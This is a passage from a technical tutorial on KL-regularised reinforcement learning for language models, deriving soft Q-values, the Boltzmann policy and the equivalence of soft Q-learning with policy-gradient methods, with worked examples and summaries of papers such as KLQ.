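$$\pi^*(a\mid s_t)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,a')/\beta}}$$

The last line is the Boltzmann policy, which is the best response to any given Q-function under the penalty, whether or not that Q-function is accurate. It replaces the greedy rule of ordinary Q-learning, which always picks the token with the highest $Q$. The second line replaces the ordinary maximum over tokens with a soft maximum, which lies between the reference policy's average of $Q$ and the largest $Q$. A token with a high $Q$ adds less to the soft maximum if the reference policy gives it a low probability, because choosing it incurs a larger penalty.

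The two-token example from the previous section has β = 1, reference probabilities of one half, and rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1 for aa, ab, ba and bb. The soft value after a is $\log\frac{e^2+e^0}{2}=1.434$. The soft value after b is 1, since both continuations earn 1. The soft value at the prompt is $\log\frac{e^{1.434}+e^{1}}{2}=1.240$, which equals $\log Z$.

| Text so far | Next token | $Q^*$ | $V^*$ | $Q^*-V^*$ | $\pi^*$ |
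|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | a | 1.434 | 1.240 | 0.194 | 0.607 |
| (prompt only) | b | 1 | 1.240 | −0.240 | 0.393 |
| a | a | 2 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| a | b | 0 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| b | a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reference policy's average reward is 1 after either first token, so an ordinary value function for that policy would assign both tokens the same value. The soft value of a is higher because the policy can still favour aa over ab. Doing so gives an average reward of 1.762 and a KL penalty of 0.328, for a soft value of 1.434. The probability of aa is the product of its two token probabilities, 0.6068 × 0.8808 = 0.534, which matches the calculation over whole responses.

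### The identity between advantage and log-ratio

Dividing the Boltzmann policy by the reference policy, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the central identity:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

A token is more likely under the policy than under the reference policy exactly when its $Q$ exceeds $V$. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities equals the soft advantage, $Q - V$, divided by β. With β = 0.1, a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference has a soft advantage of $0.1\ln 2$, or about 0.069.

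Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, an early paper on KL penalties in control, treats the log-ratio for each outcome as the penalty a controller incurs for changing a system's default behaviour. At the optimum, $Q$ minus this penalty is the same for every token. In the example, after a, the second token a has a $Q$ of 2 and a penalty of 0.566, while b has a $Q$ of 0 and a penalty of −1.434, so the difference is 1.434 for both. If the difference were larger for one token than for the others, shifting probability towards that token would raise the objective. It would also raise the token's penalty, until the differences were equal.

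The identity holds for any Q-function together with its own Boltzmann policy and the $V$ computed from it. It does not hold token by token for the soft values $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ of an arbitrary policy. For instance, the reference policy's log-ratios are all zero, but its advantages after *a* in the example are +1 and −1. The two agree only when averaged over tokens. If the identity holds at every token for a policy's own values, that policy is the best response to its own Q-function and is therefore optimal. So the log-ratios of a half-trained model are not its advantages under the reward it is being trained on.

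The identity also lets one compute $V$ (the soft maximum) and $\pi$ (the Boltzmann policy) from $Q$, and recover $Q$ from $\pi$ and $V$ by addition. With $n$ tokens in the vocabulary, $Q$ has $n$ free numbers at each state. The policy has $n-1$, because its probabilities sum to 1, and $V$ supplies the last one. A policy alone therefore fixes the differences between the Q-values at a state but not their level. In the example, adding 5 to both Q-values after a raises $V$ there by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

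That constant is not free if the rewards are known, because the value of one text enters the Q-value of the token that led to it. Combining the identity with the first Bellman equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

Since $V^*=0$ at the end of a response, we can work backwards with this equation to calculate every earlier value from the policy and the rewards. For aa, the last step is $2+0-0.566=1.434$. Some methods for learning from stored responses turn the same equation into a loss. Schulman and colleagues use the equation to show when a Q-learning update equals a policy-gradient update, which the next section covers.

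### Why text generation needs no recursion

Exponentiating the equation for $V^*$ and inserting the one for $Q^*$ gives

$$e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a)/\beta}\,e^{V^*(s_{t+1})/\beta}$$

The exponentiated values obey a linear equation, with no maximum and no logarithm. Applying it again to each later text removes every intermediate value:

$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_{k\ge t}r_k\Big)\,\Big|\,s_t\Big]$$

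The same formula with the next token held fixed gives $Q^*$. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit this result to earlier work and use it to build a method for steering a fixed model. The result is useful because the average involves only the reference policy. To estimate the best achievable value of a half-written answer, one can have the reference model finish it many times, score the results and average $e^{\text{return}/\beta}$. This does not require bootstrapping or knowing the best policy first, so the learning target stays fixed during training.

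At the prompt, the formula gives $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$. It also confirms that the two formulations have the same solution. When one multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The difficulty is now in estimating the average, because rare successes can dominate it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With β = 0.1, the average is $0.999+0.001\,e^{10}=23.0$, so $V^*$ is 0.31, and the best policy would succeed 96% of the time. But about 90% of the time, a sample of 100 answers from the reference model contains no successes, and the estimate of $V^*$ is 0. If the sample contains one success, the estimate is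 0.54.

### Origins in control and inference

The penalty came from control theory. In 2006, Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states by default, and penalised a controller by the KL divergence between the transition probabilities it chose and the default ones. The best controls then followed directly from the value function, and the exponential step above made the Bellman equation linear. A learning rule based on the linear equation converged about as fast as Q-learning on a small maze and clearly faster on a larger one.

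The soft maximum also came from work on predicting people. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer what drivers wanted to achieve from their imperfect routes. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the observations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the idea to environments that respond randomly. Their solution is a backward recursion for soft $Q$ and $V$, with a policy proportional to $e^Q$. They note that replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one turns the recursion into value iteration, the classic algorithm for computing an optimal policy. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the principle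 for games as well as control.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial, derives the same equations as a problem in conditional probability. Levine attaches to every step an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", whose probability is the exponential of the reward. The policy then answers the question of how likely each action is, given that this step and all later ones turn out to be optimal. With the reference policy as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

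$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{e^{V^*(s)/\beta}}$$

The fraction is the likelihood divided by the evidence, and the soft values are β times the logarithms of the two. Levine himself uses a uniform prior and notes that the reward can absorb any other prior.

This reading is exact only for deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, assuming success also makes lucky ones look more probable than they are. The computed Q-value is then $r+\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{V(s')/\beta}$ instead of the correct $r+\mathbb{E}\,V(s')$. Levine warns that the resulting behaviour is risk-seeking. In the earlier example where a tool picks the second token at random, the value of opening with a is 1.434 under the first formula and 1 under the second. Levine's remedy is to fit a policy while holding the environment's probabilities fixed, which restores the correct equation.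 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had already derived that equation by not letting actions depend on future states.

### Two conventions for Q

Papers differ on where to put the reference policy. The KL penalty splits into two parts,

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and measures how spread out the policy is. Schulman and colleagues keep the penalty whole. Rafailov and colleagues move the first part into the reward, which leaves only an entropy bonus. The resulting Q-function, here $\tilde Q$, differs from $Q$ by the reference term, while $V$ and the policy stay the same:

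| | Reference outside the reward | Reference inside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a token | $r$ | $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Regulariser | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
| Q-function | $Q$ | $\tilde Q=Q+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Value | $\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$ | $\beta\log\sum_a e^{\tilde Q/\beta}$ |
| Policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$ | $e^{(\tilde Q-V)/\beta}$ |

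The second convention is convenient because it matches how a language model computes probabilities. The network outputs one number per token, the logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. The policy in the right-hand column has the same form, so one can read the logits, times β, as $\tilde Q$. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so $\tilde Q$ again has a free constant in each state. In the first convention, $Q/\beta$ is instead a correction added to the reference model's logits. The difference matters when comparing papers because the two conventions give different values for the same tokens. In the example, the two first tokens have $Q$-values of 1.434 and 1 but $\tilde Q$-values of 0.741 and 0.307. With an uneven reference policy, even the ranking of tokens can differ between the conventions.

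The split also suggests another interpretation of the penalty. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suppose that the reference policy is the optimal maximum-entropy policy for some unknown reward, with an entropy bonus of the same strength β. Training with the KL penalty then finds the best policy for the sum of that unknown reward and the new one. This gives a reason for the penalty besides limiting drift from the reference policy, though a pretrained or fine-tuned language model need not be optimal for any simple reward.

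Since the assumption often fails, Wang and colleagues also give the two parts separate coefficients. In tests on three simulated robots, this raised the average total reward from 5,418 with the standard penalty to 5,488 on the first robot, from 3,864 to 4,401 on the second and from 4,019 to 5,568 on the third. The first gain is smaller than the variation between runs. On the second robot, both methods did worse than the policy they started from, which scored 5,134.

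### Weak and strong penalties

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. As β grows, the soft maximum approaches the reference policy's plain average, and the policy approaches the reference policy. For large β,

$$V^*(s)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R\mid s]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R\mid s]}{2\beta}$$

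where $R$ is the return from $s$ onwards. The second term is the gain from being able to favour the better continuations, and it is larger when returns vary more. As β shrinks towards zero, the soft maximum becomes the ordinary maximum over tokens that the reference policy can produce, and the soft Bellman equations become those of ordinary Q-learning. In the example, the value after a is 1.05 with β = 10, 1.43 with β = 1 and 1.93 with β = 0.1. The probability of starting with a rises from 0.501 to 0.607 and then to 0.9999.

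Nothing requires β to be the same for every prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this to address sharpening, the tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate probability on solutions that the model already finds easily. Suppose the goal is that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They prove that the optimal policy is then the ordinary one with a different penalty for each prompt:

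$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate of the optimal policy. With $k=4$, a prompt that this policy solves 90% of the time gets a penalty 250 times stronger than β. One that it solves 10% of the time gets a penalty about a third as strong.

### Maximum-entropy learning without a reference

If the reference policy is uniform over a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the KL divergence is $\log n$ minus the entropy, so the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, up to a constant for each token. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and Levine worked on. The identity still holds, up to that constant, with $\log\pi$ in place of the log-ratio. Dropping the reference model would also save memory and computation.

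For language, however, the reference policy contains most of the information about which text is sensible. Suppose one of $10^{250}$ possible responses earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. With an entropy bonus on the whole response, the optimal policy writes gibberish almost all the time unless β is below about 0.002. With a KL penalty towards a reference model that already gives the good response a probability of one in a thousand, the optimal policy gives that response a probability above one half if β is below 0.14.

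Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested the idea in practice. They started from SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and works well on stored preference pairs. They derived SimPO's loss by repeating the DPO derivation with an entropy bonus of strength α in place of the KL penalty, then setting α to a constant divided by the response's length and adding a fixed margin between chosen and rejected responses. The length step is less rigorous, because the normalising term cancels only if both responses have the same α.

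They then tested whether the same objective works online, where the model learns from responses it generates during training. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO with either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

- **1 billion parameters.** At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty works well, every entropy setting led to over-optimisation. At $10^{-7}$ the results were reasonable, but a run with no bonus at all also won about 50% of comparisons. Well-behaved KL runs won 50–55%, and the fine-tuned starting model 30–35%.
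- **2.8 billion parameters.** No entropy run beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. The KL-penalised version did well at a rate 20 times higher, with the same number of steps.

Entropy rose in the failed runs and fell or held steady in the successful ones, so the entropy bonus may have encouraged the failures. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stabilise the larger model, and penalising entropy instead of rewarding it stabilised only the smaller one. The two models ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the reference model, but only the larger one collapsed, so distance from the reference model cannot by itself explain the collapse.

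Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these problems because its data are fixed and its margin partly replaces the reference model. In DPO training, the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could approximate it. The experiments cover one task and two small models, and the link between entropy and failure is a correlation. They still show that an objective can satisfy the identity exactly and train badly.

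### Training without the penalty

With β = 0, the identity gives much less information. Every token that an optimal policy uses has $Q^*=V^*$, and every other token has $Q^*\le V^*$. Any token with positive probability is therefore a best choice, but the probabilities no longer measure how much better it is than the others. The optimal probabilities are also not unique. If a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies its correct answers. Any positive β makes the probabilities unique, because the optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Matrenok and colleagues therefore call KL regularisation a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies.

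A weaker form of the link can hold within each update if the algorithm penalises KL divergence from the policy that produced the latest samples. For fixed Q-values, the best update then satisfies the identity, with the sampling policy as the reference. After several exact updates of this kind, the log-ratio between the current model and the starting model is the sum of the soft advantages from each update, divided by the penalty strength. PPO's clipping limits updates more crudely and gives no such formula.

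Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on post-training, that the first work on training language models with human feedback adjusted β, the weight on the KL penalty, during training. A controller raised β when the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by up to 2% at a time. Developers later settled on a small constant, and the open-instruct training library now uses 0.05. Training against a learned reward model still generally uses the penalty.

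The newest recipes for agents that use tools often omit the KL penalty, as many reasoning recipes do. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

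These developers worry mostly about a different kind of drift, between the model being trained and the one that generated its samples. Long tasks, delayed updates and small numerical differences between the generation and training software can cause it. In TMax, instability appeared beyond about ten turns and was absent below five. The remedies exclude tokens whose probabilities under the two models differ too much, but do not pull the model back towards its starting point.

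A model trained without a penalty does not necessarily drift far. Lambert cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends to reach ones close to the original model in KL divergence. But soft advantages cannot be recovered from the log-ratios of such a model as they can at the optimum of a penalised objective. Not all recent work has abandoned the penalty, and Matrenok and colleagues point to studies where carefully designed KL-regularised objectives improved both reasoning and stability.

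## When a Q-learning update equals a policy-gradient update

Soft Q-learning (Q-learning with soft values) has the same optimum as policy-gradient methods with a KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues proved that their updates are also related. If the current policy produced the samples, a gradient step of soft Q-learning is, on average, a policy-gradient step plus a step that fits a value function. They offered this as a partial explanation for why Q-learning can work well even when its Q-values are very inaccurate. KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), a method from 2025, uses this relationship to train language models by regression, with results close to those of PPO.

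### The calculation for a single action

Start with the bandit case and a single prompt. The value-based method keeps an estimate $q_\theta(a)$ of the reward of each action $a$ and samples from the Boltzmann policy $\pi_\theta$ for that estimate. It learns by minimising the squared error

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big(q_\theta(a)-r\big)^2$$

Treating the sampling distribution as fixed, the gradient of this loss is the average of $(q_\theta-r)\nabla q_\theta$. The identity from the previous section lets us write $q_\theta(a)=v_\theta+\beta\,\ell_\theta(a)$, where $v_\theta$ is the soft value computed from $q_\theta$ and $\ell_\theta(a)$ is the log-ratio. Substituting this in both places gives

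$$\nabla L=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)+\nabla v_\theta\big)\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(a)+v_\theta-r\big)\Big]$$

The derivation mostly consists of multiplying out the brackets and averaging. As in the earlier sections, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times a constant averages to zero, and $\ell_\theta$ averages to the KL divergence. Also, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times $r$ averages to the gradient of the expected reward, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times $\ell_\theta$ averages to the gradient of the KL divergence.

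With $J(\pi_\theta)$ for the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the result is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta)+\big(v_\theta-J(\pi_\theta)\big)\nabla v_\theta$$

The first term is $-\beta$ times the policy gradient. The sign is negative because training minimises $L$ and maximises $J$. The second term is the gradient of $\tfrac12(v_\theta-J)^2$ with $J$ treated as a fixed target, so it moves the soft value towards the score that the current policy achieves. An actor-critic method makes the same two adjustments, the first to its actor and the second to its critic.

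### A check with two arms

Suppose there are two arms with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each arm half the time, and $\beta=1$. The table gives both parts of the gradient at two starting points. Each pair of numbers gives the values for the first and second arm.

| | $q=(0,\,0)$ | $q=(2,\,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.881, 0.119) |
| Soft value $v$ | 0 | 1.434 |
| Achieved score $J$ | 0.5 | 0.553 |
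| Policy-gradient part, $-\beta\nabla J$ | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.105, −0.105) |
| Value-error part, $(v-J)\nabla v$ | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.776, 0.105) |
| Loss gradient | (−0.5, 0) | (0.881, 0) |

One can also compute the last row directly by multiplying each arm's probability by its error and adding the results. At $q=(0,0)$, the first arm has probability 0.5 and error −1, and the second arm has no error, so the sum gives the same answer.

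In the first column, the value part raises both estimates equally (training moves against the gradient), so it does not change the policy. Levine explains that this term sets the constant in each state's Q-values, which the policy alone does not determine.

In the second column, the estimate for the first arm is too high, and most of the change in the policy comes from the term that fits the value. A training step narrows the gap between the two estimates by 0.881 times the step size, of which 0.671 comes from the value term and 0.210 from the policy gradient. The value term affects the policy because one table of numbers encodes both the policy and the value. If the policy and $V$ have separate parameters, the value term changes only $V$. Networks in which they share some layers fall between these two cases.

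### Responses with several tokens

For longer sequences, soft Q-learning needs a target for each $Q(s_t,y_t)$. Schulman and colleagues use an $n$-step target, which adds up the rewards and penalties over $n$ tokens and then bootstraps from the soft value of the text reached. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy at $s_t$. Without discounting, define

$$\delta_t=r_t-\beta D_t+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-V_\theta(s_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}\delta_{t+d}$$

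The target is then $V_\theta(s_t)+\beta D_t+\Delta_t$. The term $\beta D_t$ cancels the penalty at the current token, which the Q-function leaves out. The same substitution as before gives

$$\nabla L=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\Delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)+\beta\,\nabla D_t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t\,\nabla V_\theta(s_t)\big]$$

The first average is the gradient that an $n$-step actor-critic method uses for its policy, with $\Delta_t$ as the estimated advantage. The last term moves $V_\theta(s_t)$ towards $V_\theta(s_t)+\Delta_t$, which is how the method fits its critic. If the $n$ steps reach the end of the response, there is no bootstrapping, and the policy part is REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token.

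### What the equality requires

The two updates are equal only if the current policy produced the samples. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) analyses the case where another policy $\mu$ produced them and the KL penalty is also measured from $\mu$. For each sample, the policy gradient then equals the regression gradient multiplied by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, so the two coincide when $\pi_\theta=\mu$. A response that is three times as likely under the model being trained as under the model that generated it gets three times as much weight in the policy gradient as in the regression gradient.

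Dropping that ratio from the policy gradient does not fix the mismatch. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, simulated this with a small table of responses sampled from the reference policy. The KL-penalised policy gradient failed to reach the optimal policy, but a squared loss did.

In the two-armed example, let $g$ be the gap between the two estimates, which is 1 at the optimum, and suppose all samples come from the reference policy. The squared loss moves $g$ in proportion to $1-g$, so it stops at 1. The uncorrected policy gradient moves $g$ in proportion to $0.25-g\,\pi_1\pi_2$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the current probabilities of the two arms. The product $g\,\pi_1\pi_2$ never exceeds 0.224, so $g$ keeps growing and the probability of choosing the first arm approaches 1. The penalty is too weak to stop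 this because it uses the current policy's probabilities, while the reward term still uses samples from the reference policy.

The equality requires on-policy samples, so it holds only for the first step on each batch. After that step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and fresh samples are needed. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, reach the same limit starting from a squared loss over pairs of responses to one prompt. This loss is zero if differences in reward equal $\beta$ times differences in log-ratio. They measure the log-ratios relative to the policy at the start of the update, so all of them are zero at first. The first gradient step then matches REINFORCE with the group's average reward as baseline, up to a constant factor. From the second step onwards, the log-ratios are no longer zero and the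 two methods differ.

This first-step result holds for responses from any source, but the REINFORCE formula is the gradient of expected reward only if the current model generated the responses. Yao and colleagues warn that plain REINFORCE can converge to a poor policy when the training data is badly distributed.

Three further qualifications apply even with fresh samples:

- **The equality holds on average.** In the derivation, the log-ratio of the sampled token cancels against the KL divergence only after averaging over tokens. In a finite batch the two gradient estimates differ, and one may be noisier than the other.
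- **The value loss gets a large weight.** Dividing the loss gradient by $\beta$ gives a standard policy gradient plus the value-loss gradient with weight $1/\beta$. That weight is 20 for $\beta=0.05$ and 100 for $\beta=0.01$.
- **The gradient ignores changes in the sampling distribution.** The loss depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy determines both the errors and how often each action appears. The equality concerns the gradient through the errors alone. Tang and colleagues show for their squared loss that including the other part leaves the optimum unchanged but alters the path to it.

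Tang and colleagues also show that the match holds without a value network. Their loss is the variance, across responses to the same prompt, of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every response, so its variance is zero. On fresh samples, the gradient through the errors equals the policy gradient times $-\beta$. The average over the other responses replaces the soft value, and with a finite group the update is close to leave-one-out REINFORCE.

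### Damped Q-learning and the natural gradient

The direction of an ordinary gradient step depends on how the parameters encode the policy. For example, doubling the scale of one parameter changes the direction, even though the set of possible policies is the same. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities.

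The natural gradient is also the solution to a regression, as Schulman and colleagues recall from earlier work by Kakade. The regression chooses the parameter change so that the log-probability of each sampled action changes by a small step size times its advantage. Because soft Q-learning is also a regression, Schulman and colleagues asked whether the two regressions could be made to match.

Plain soft Q-learning does not match, because it fits each Q-value all the way to its new target. The match requires damping, which means setting the target only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old Q-value to the new one. Suppose also that the update leaves $V$ unchanged, since otherwise $V$ would absorb part of the measured advantage. The squared error is then $\beta^2$ times

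$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big[\Delta_t-\beta(\ell_t-D_t)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\ell_t$ and $D_t$ belong to the old policy. The square bracket is the advantage, corrected for the gradient of the current KL penalty. For small changes this is the natural-gradient regression with step size $\alpha/\beta$. (The last line of the published derivation drops a factor of $\beta$, so that the step size appears to be $\alpha$.)

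If every state has its own free parameters and the Q-values are exact, the damped update has a simple closed form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)/\beta}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the new policy is the Boltzmann policy for the old policy's Q-function. Repeating this step is called soft policy iteration. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a policy between the old one and that Boltzmann policy.

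In the two-armed example with $\alpha=0.5$, the first three updates raise the probability of the better arm from 0.5 to 0.622, 0.679 and then 0.706. The probability converges to 0.731, and each update halves the remaining distance in log-odds.

Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, prove that this pattern is general. They study discounted problems with an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference policy. With exact Q-values, the number of updates needed to bring the error below $\epsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The bound they cite for the natural gradient without regularisation at a fixed step size grows with $1/\epsilon$. Near the optimum, full steps with $\alpha=1$ converge faster still. If the Q-values are inexact, the error shrinks at the same rate until it reaches a floor proportional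 to the error in the Q-values.

These guarantees assume that the probabilities in each state can be set independently. This assumption does not hold for a language model, because the same weights determine its probabilities for every text.

### The Atari tests

Schulman and colleagues tested their theory on Atari video games, a standard benchmark at the time. They used a uniform reference policy.

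The first test compared two ways of adding an entropy bonus to the policy gradient. A common shortcut adds the bonus for the current step but ignores how an action affects the bonuses at later steps. The equality with soft Q-learning holds only if the later bonuses are included too. With $\beta=0.01$ and 320 million frames of training, including them gave the same or possibly better scores, even though the settings had been tuned for the shortcut.

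The second test compared soft Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning, using two runs per game. Replacing the maximum in the target with a soft maximum seemed to help slightly when the target included an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty against the uniform policy, it performed worse. The two versions differ only by a constant reward of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions at each step. A positive constant encourages longer episodes, so the apparent benefit may have come from the constant rather than the soft maximum. For text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an entropy bonus adds $11.5\beta$ more reward per token than a KL penalty against the uniform policy, which favours longer responses.

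In the third test, the researchers compared the two updates directly. They replaced the update in A2C, an actor-critic method, with a Q-learning update and kept everything else the same, including the network, the parallel games and the updates every five steps. They built the Q-function, $V_\theta+\beta\log\pi_\theta$, from A2C's value and policy outputs.

With $\beta=0.01$, the theory implies a value-loss weight of 100, whereas A2C normally uses 0.5. At a weight of 100, learning was unstable for both soft Q-learning and A2C, which is consistent with the equality. Because the exact Q-learning loss was unusable at that $\beta$, the researchers rescaled the gradients flowing into the policy and value outputs to restore the usual balance. This in effect gave the two parts of the Q-function different learning rates.

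After this change, the learning curves were "almost identical in most games". The Q-learning version also trained stably without a target network, the slowly updated copy of the Q-function that such methods often need. The curves are averages over three random seeds, and the researchers judged the match by eye. The result suggests that sampling noise does not make the two methods learn very differently under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about standard Q-learning, which uses stored experience and a single squared loss.

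### KL-regularised Q-learning

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), value-based training of language models takes extra design work because the network is built to output a policy. A newly initialised Q-function would discard what the model learned in earlier training. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using the identity to define $Q_\theta$ as $V_\theta$ plus $\beta$ times the language model's own log-ratio.

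The policy starts as the fine-tuned model, and $V_\theta$ is a new numerical output attached to the same network. At the start every log-ratio is zero, so every token in a state has the same Q-value. Training then adjusts $Q_\theta$ by regression, which changes the policy without a separate policy loss.

The regression targets are λ-returns, which blend targets that bootstrap after one token, two tokens and so on. A one-token target would carry information back very slowly, since the reward model scores only the finished response. The temporal-difference error at each token is

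$$\delta_t=r_t+V_\theta(s_{t+1})-Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)$$

The KL penalty does not appear explicitly because $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ already equals the policy's average Q-value there minus the penalty. KLQ computes the target from the network as it stood when it wrote the responses, then minimises the squared error:

$$G_t=Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,y_t)+\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big(Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)-G_t\big)^2$$

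Substituting the definition of $Q_\theta$ makes the resemblance to PPO visible. With PPO's usual KL penalty on each token, its temporal-difference error is exactly the same $\delta_t$. The sum in $G_t$ is therefore PPO's advantage estimate $\hat A_t$, and the KLQ loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V_\theta(s_t)-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\hat A_t\Big)^2$$

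At the first update after sampling, the new and old networks are the same, so the error is simply $-\hat A_t$. The policy part of the gradient is then proportional to PPO's for every sample, and not only on average. (Implementations of PPO often also rescale the advantages within a batch. KLQ has no such step.)

After the first update, PPO and KLQ limit policy changes differently. PPO removes a token from the policy gradient once clipping applies, while KLQ's error shrinks as the policy moves towards its target. With $\beta=0.05$ and $V$ unchanged, a token with an advantage of 0.01 reaches its target when it is 1.22 times as likely as before, which is close to PPO's usual clipping limit of 1.2. A token with an advantage of 0.1 must become 7.4 times as likely to reach its target. For large advantages, KLQ's loss therefore permits much bigger changes than PPO's clipping, so the learning rate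 and the number of updates have to limit them.

Brown and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 192 responses, with one update per pass. Schulman and colleagues' result therefore applies only to the first of every four updates. Brown and colleagues say this is why KLQ does not reduce to a simple policy-gradient method, and they prove a different kind of equivalence for it.

### Matching KLQ to a modified PPO

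Their Proposition 4.1 compares the solutions the methods reach when they solve each batch exactly, whereas Schulman and colleagues compared single gradient steps. It uses a damped target, which multiplies the sum of temporal-difference errors by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, as in the natural-gradient result.

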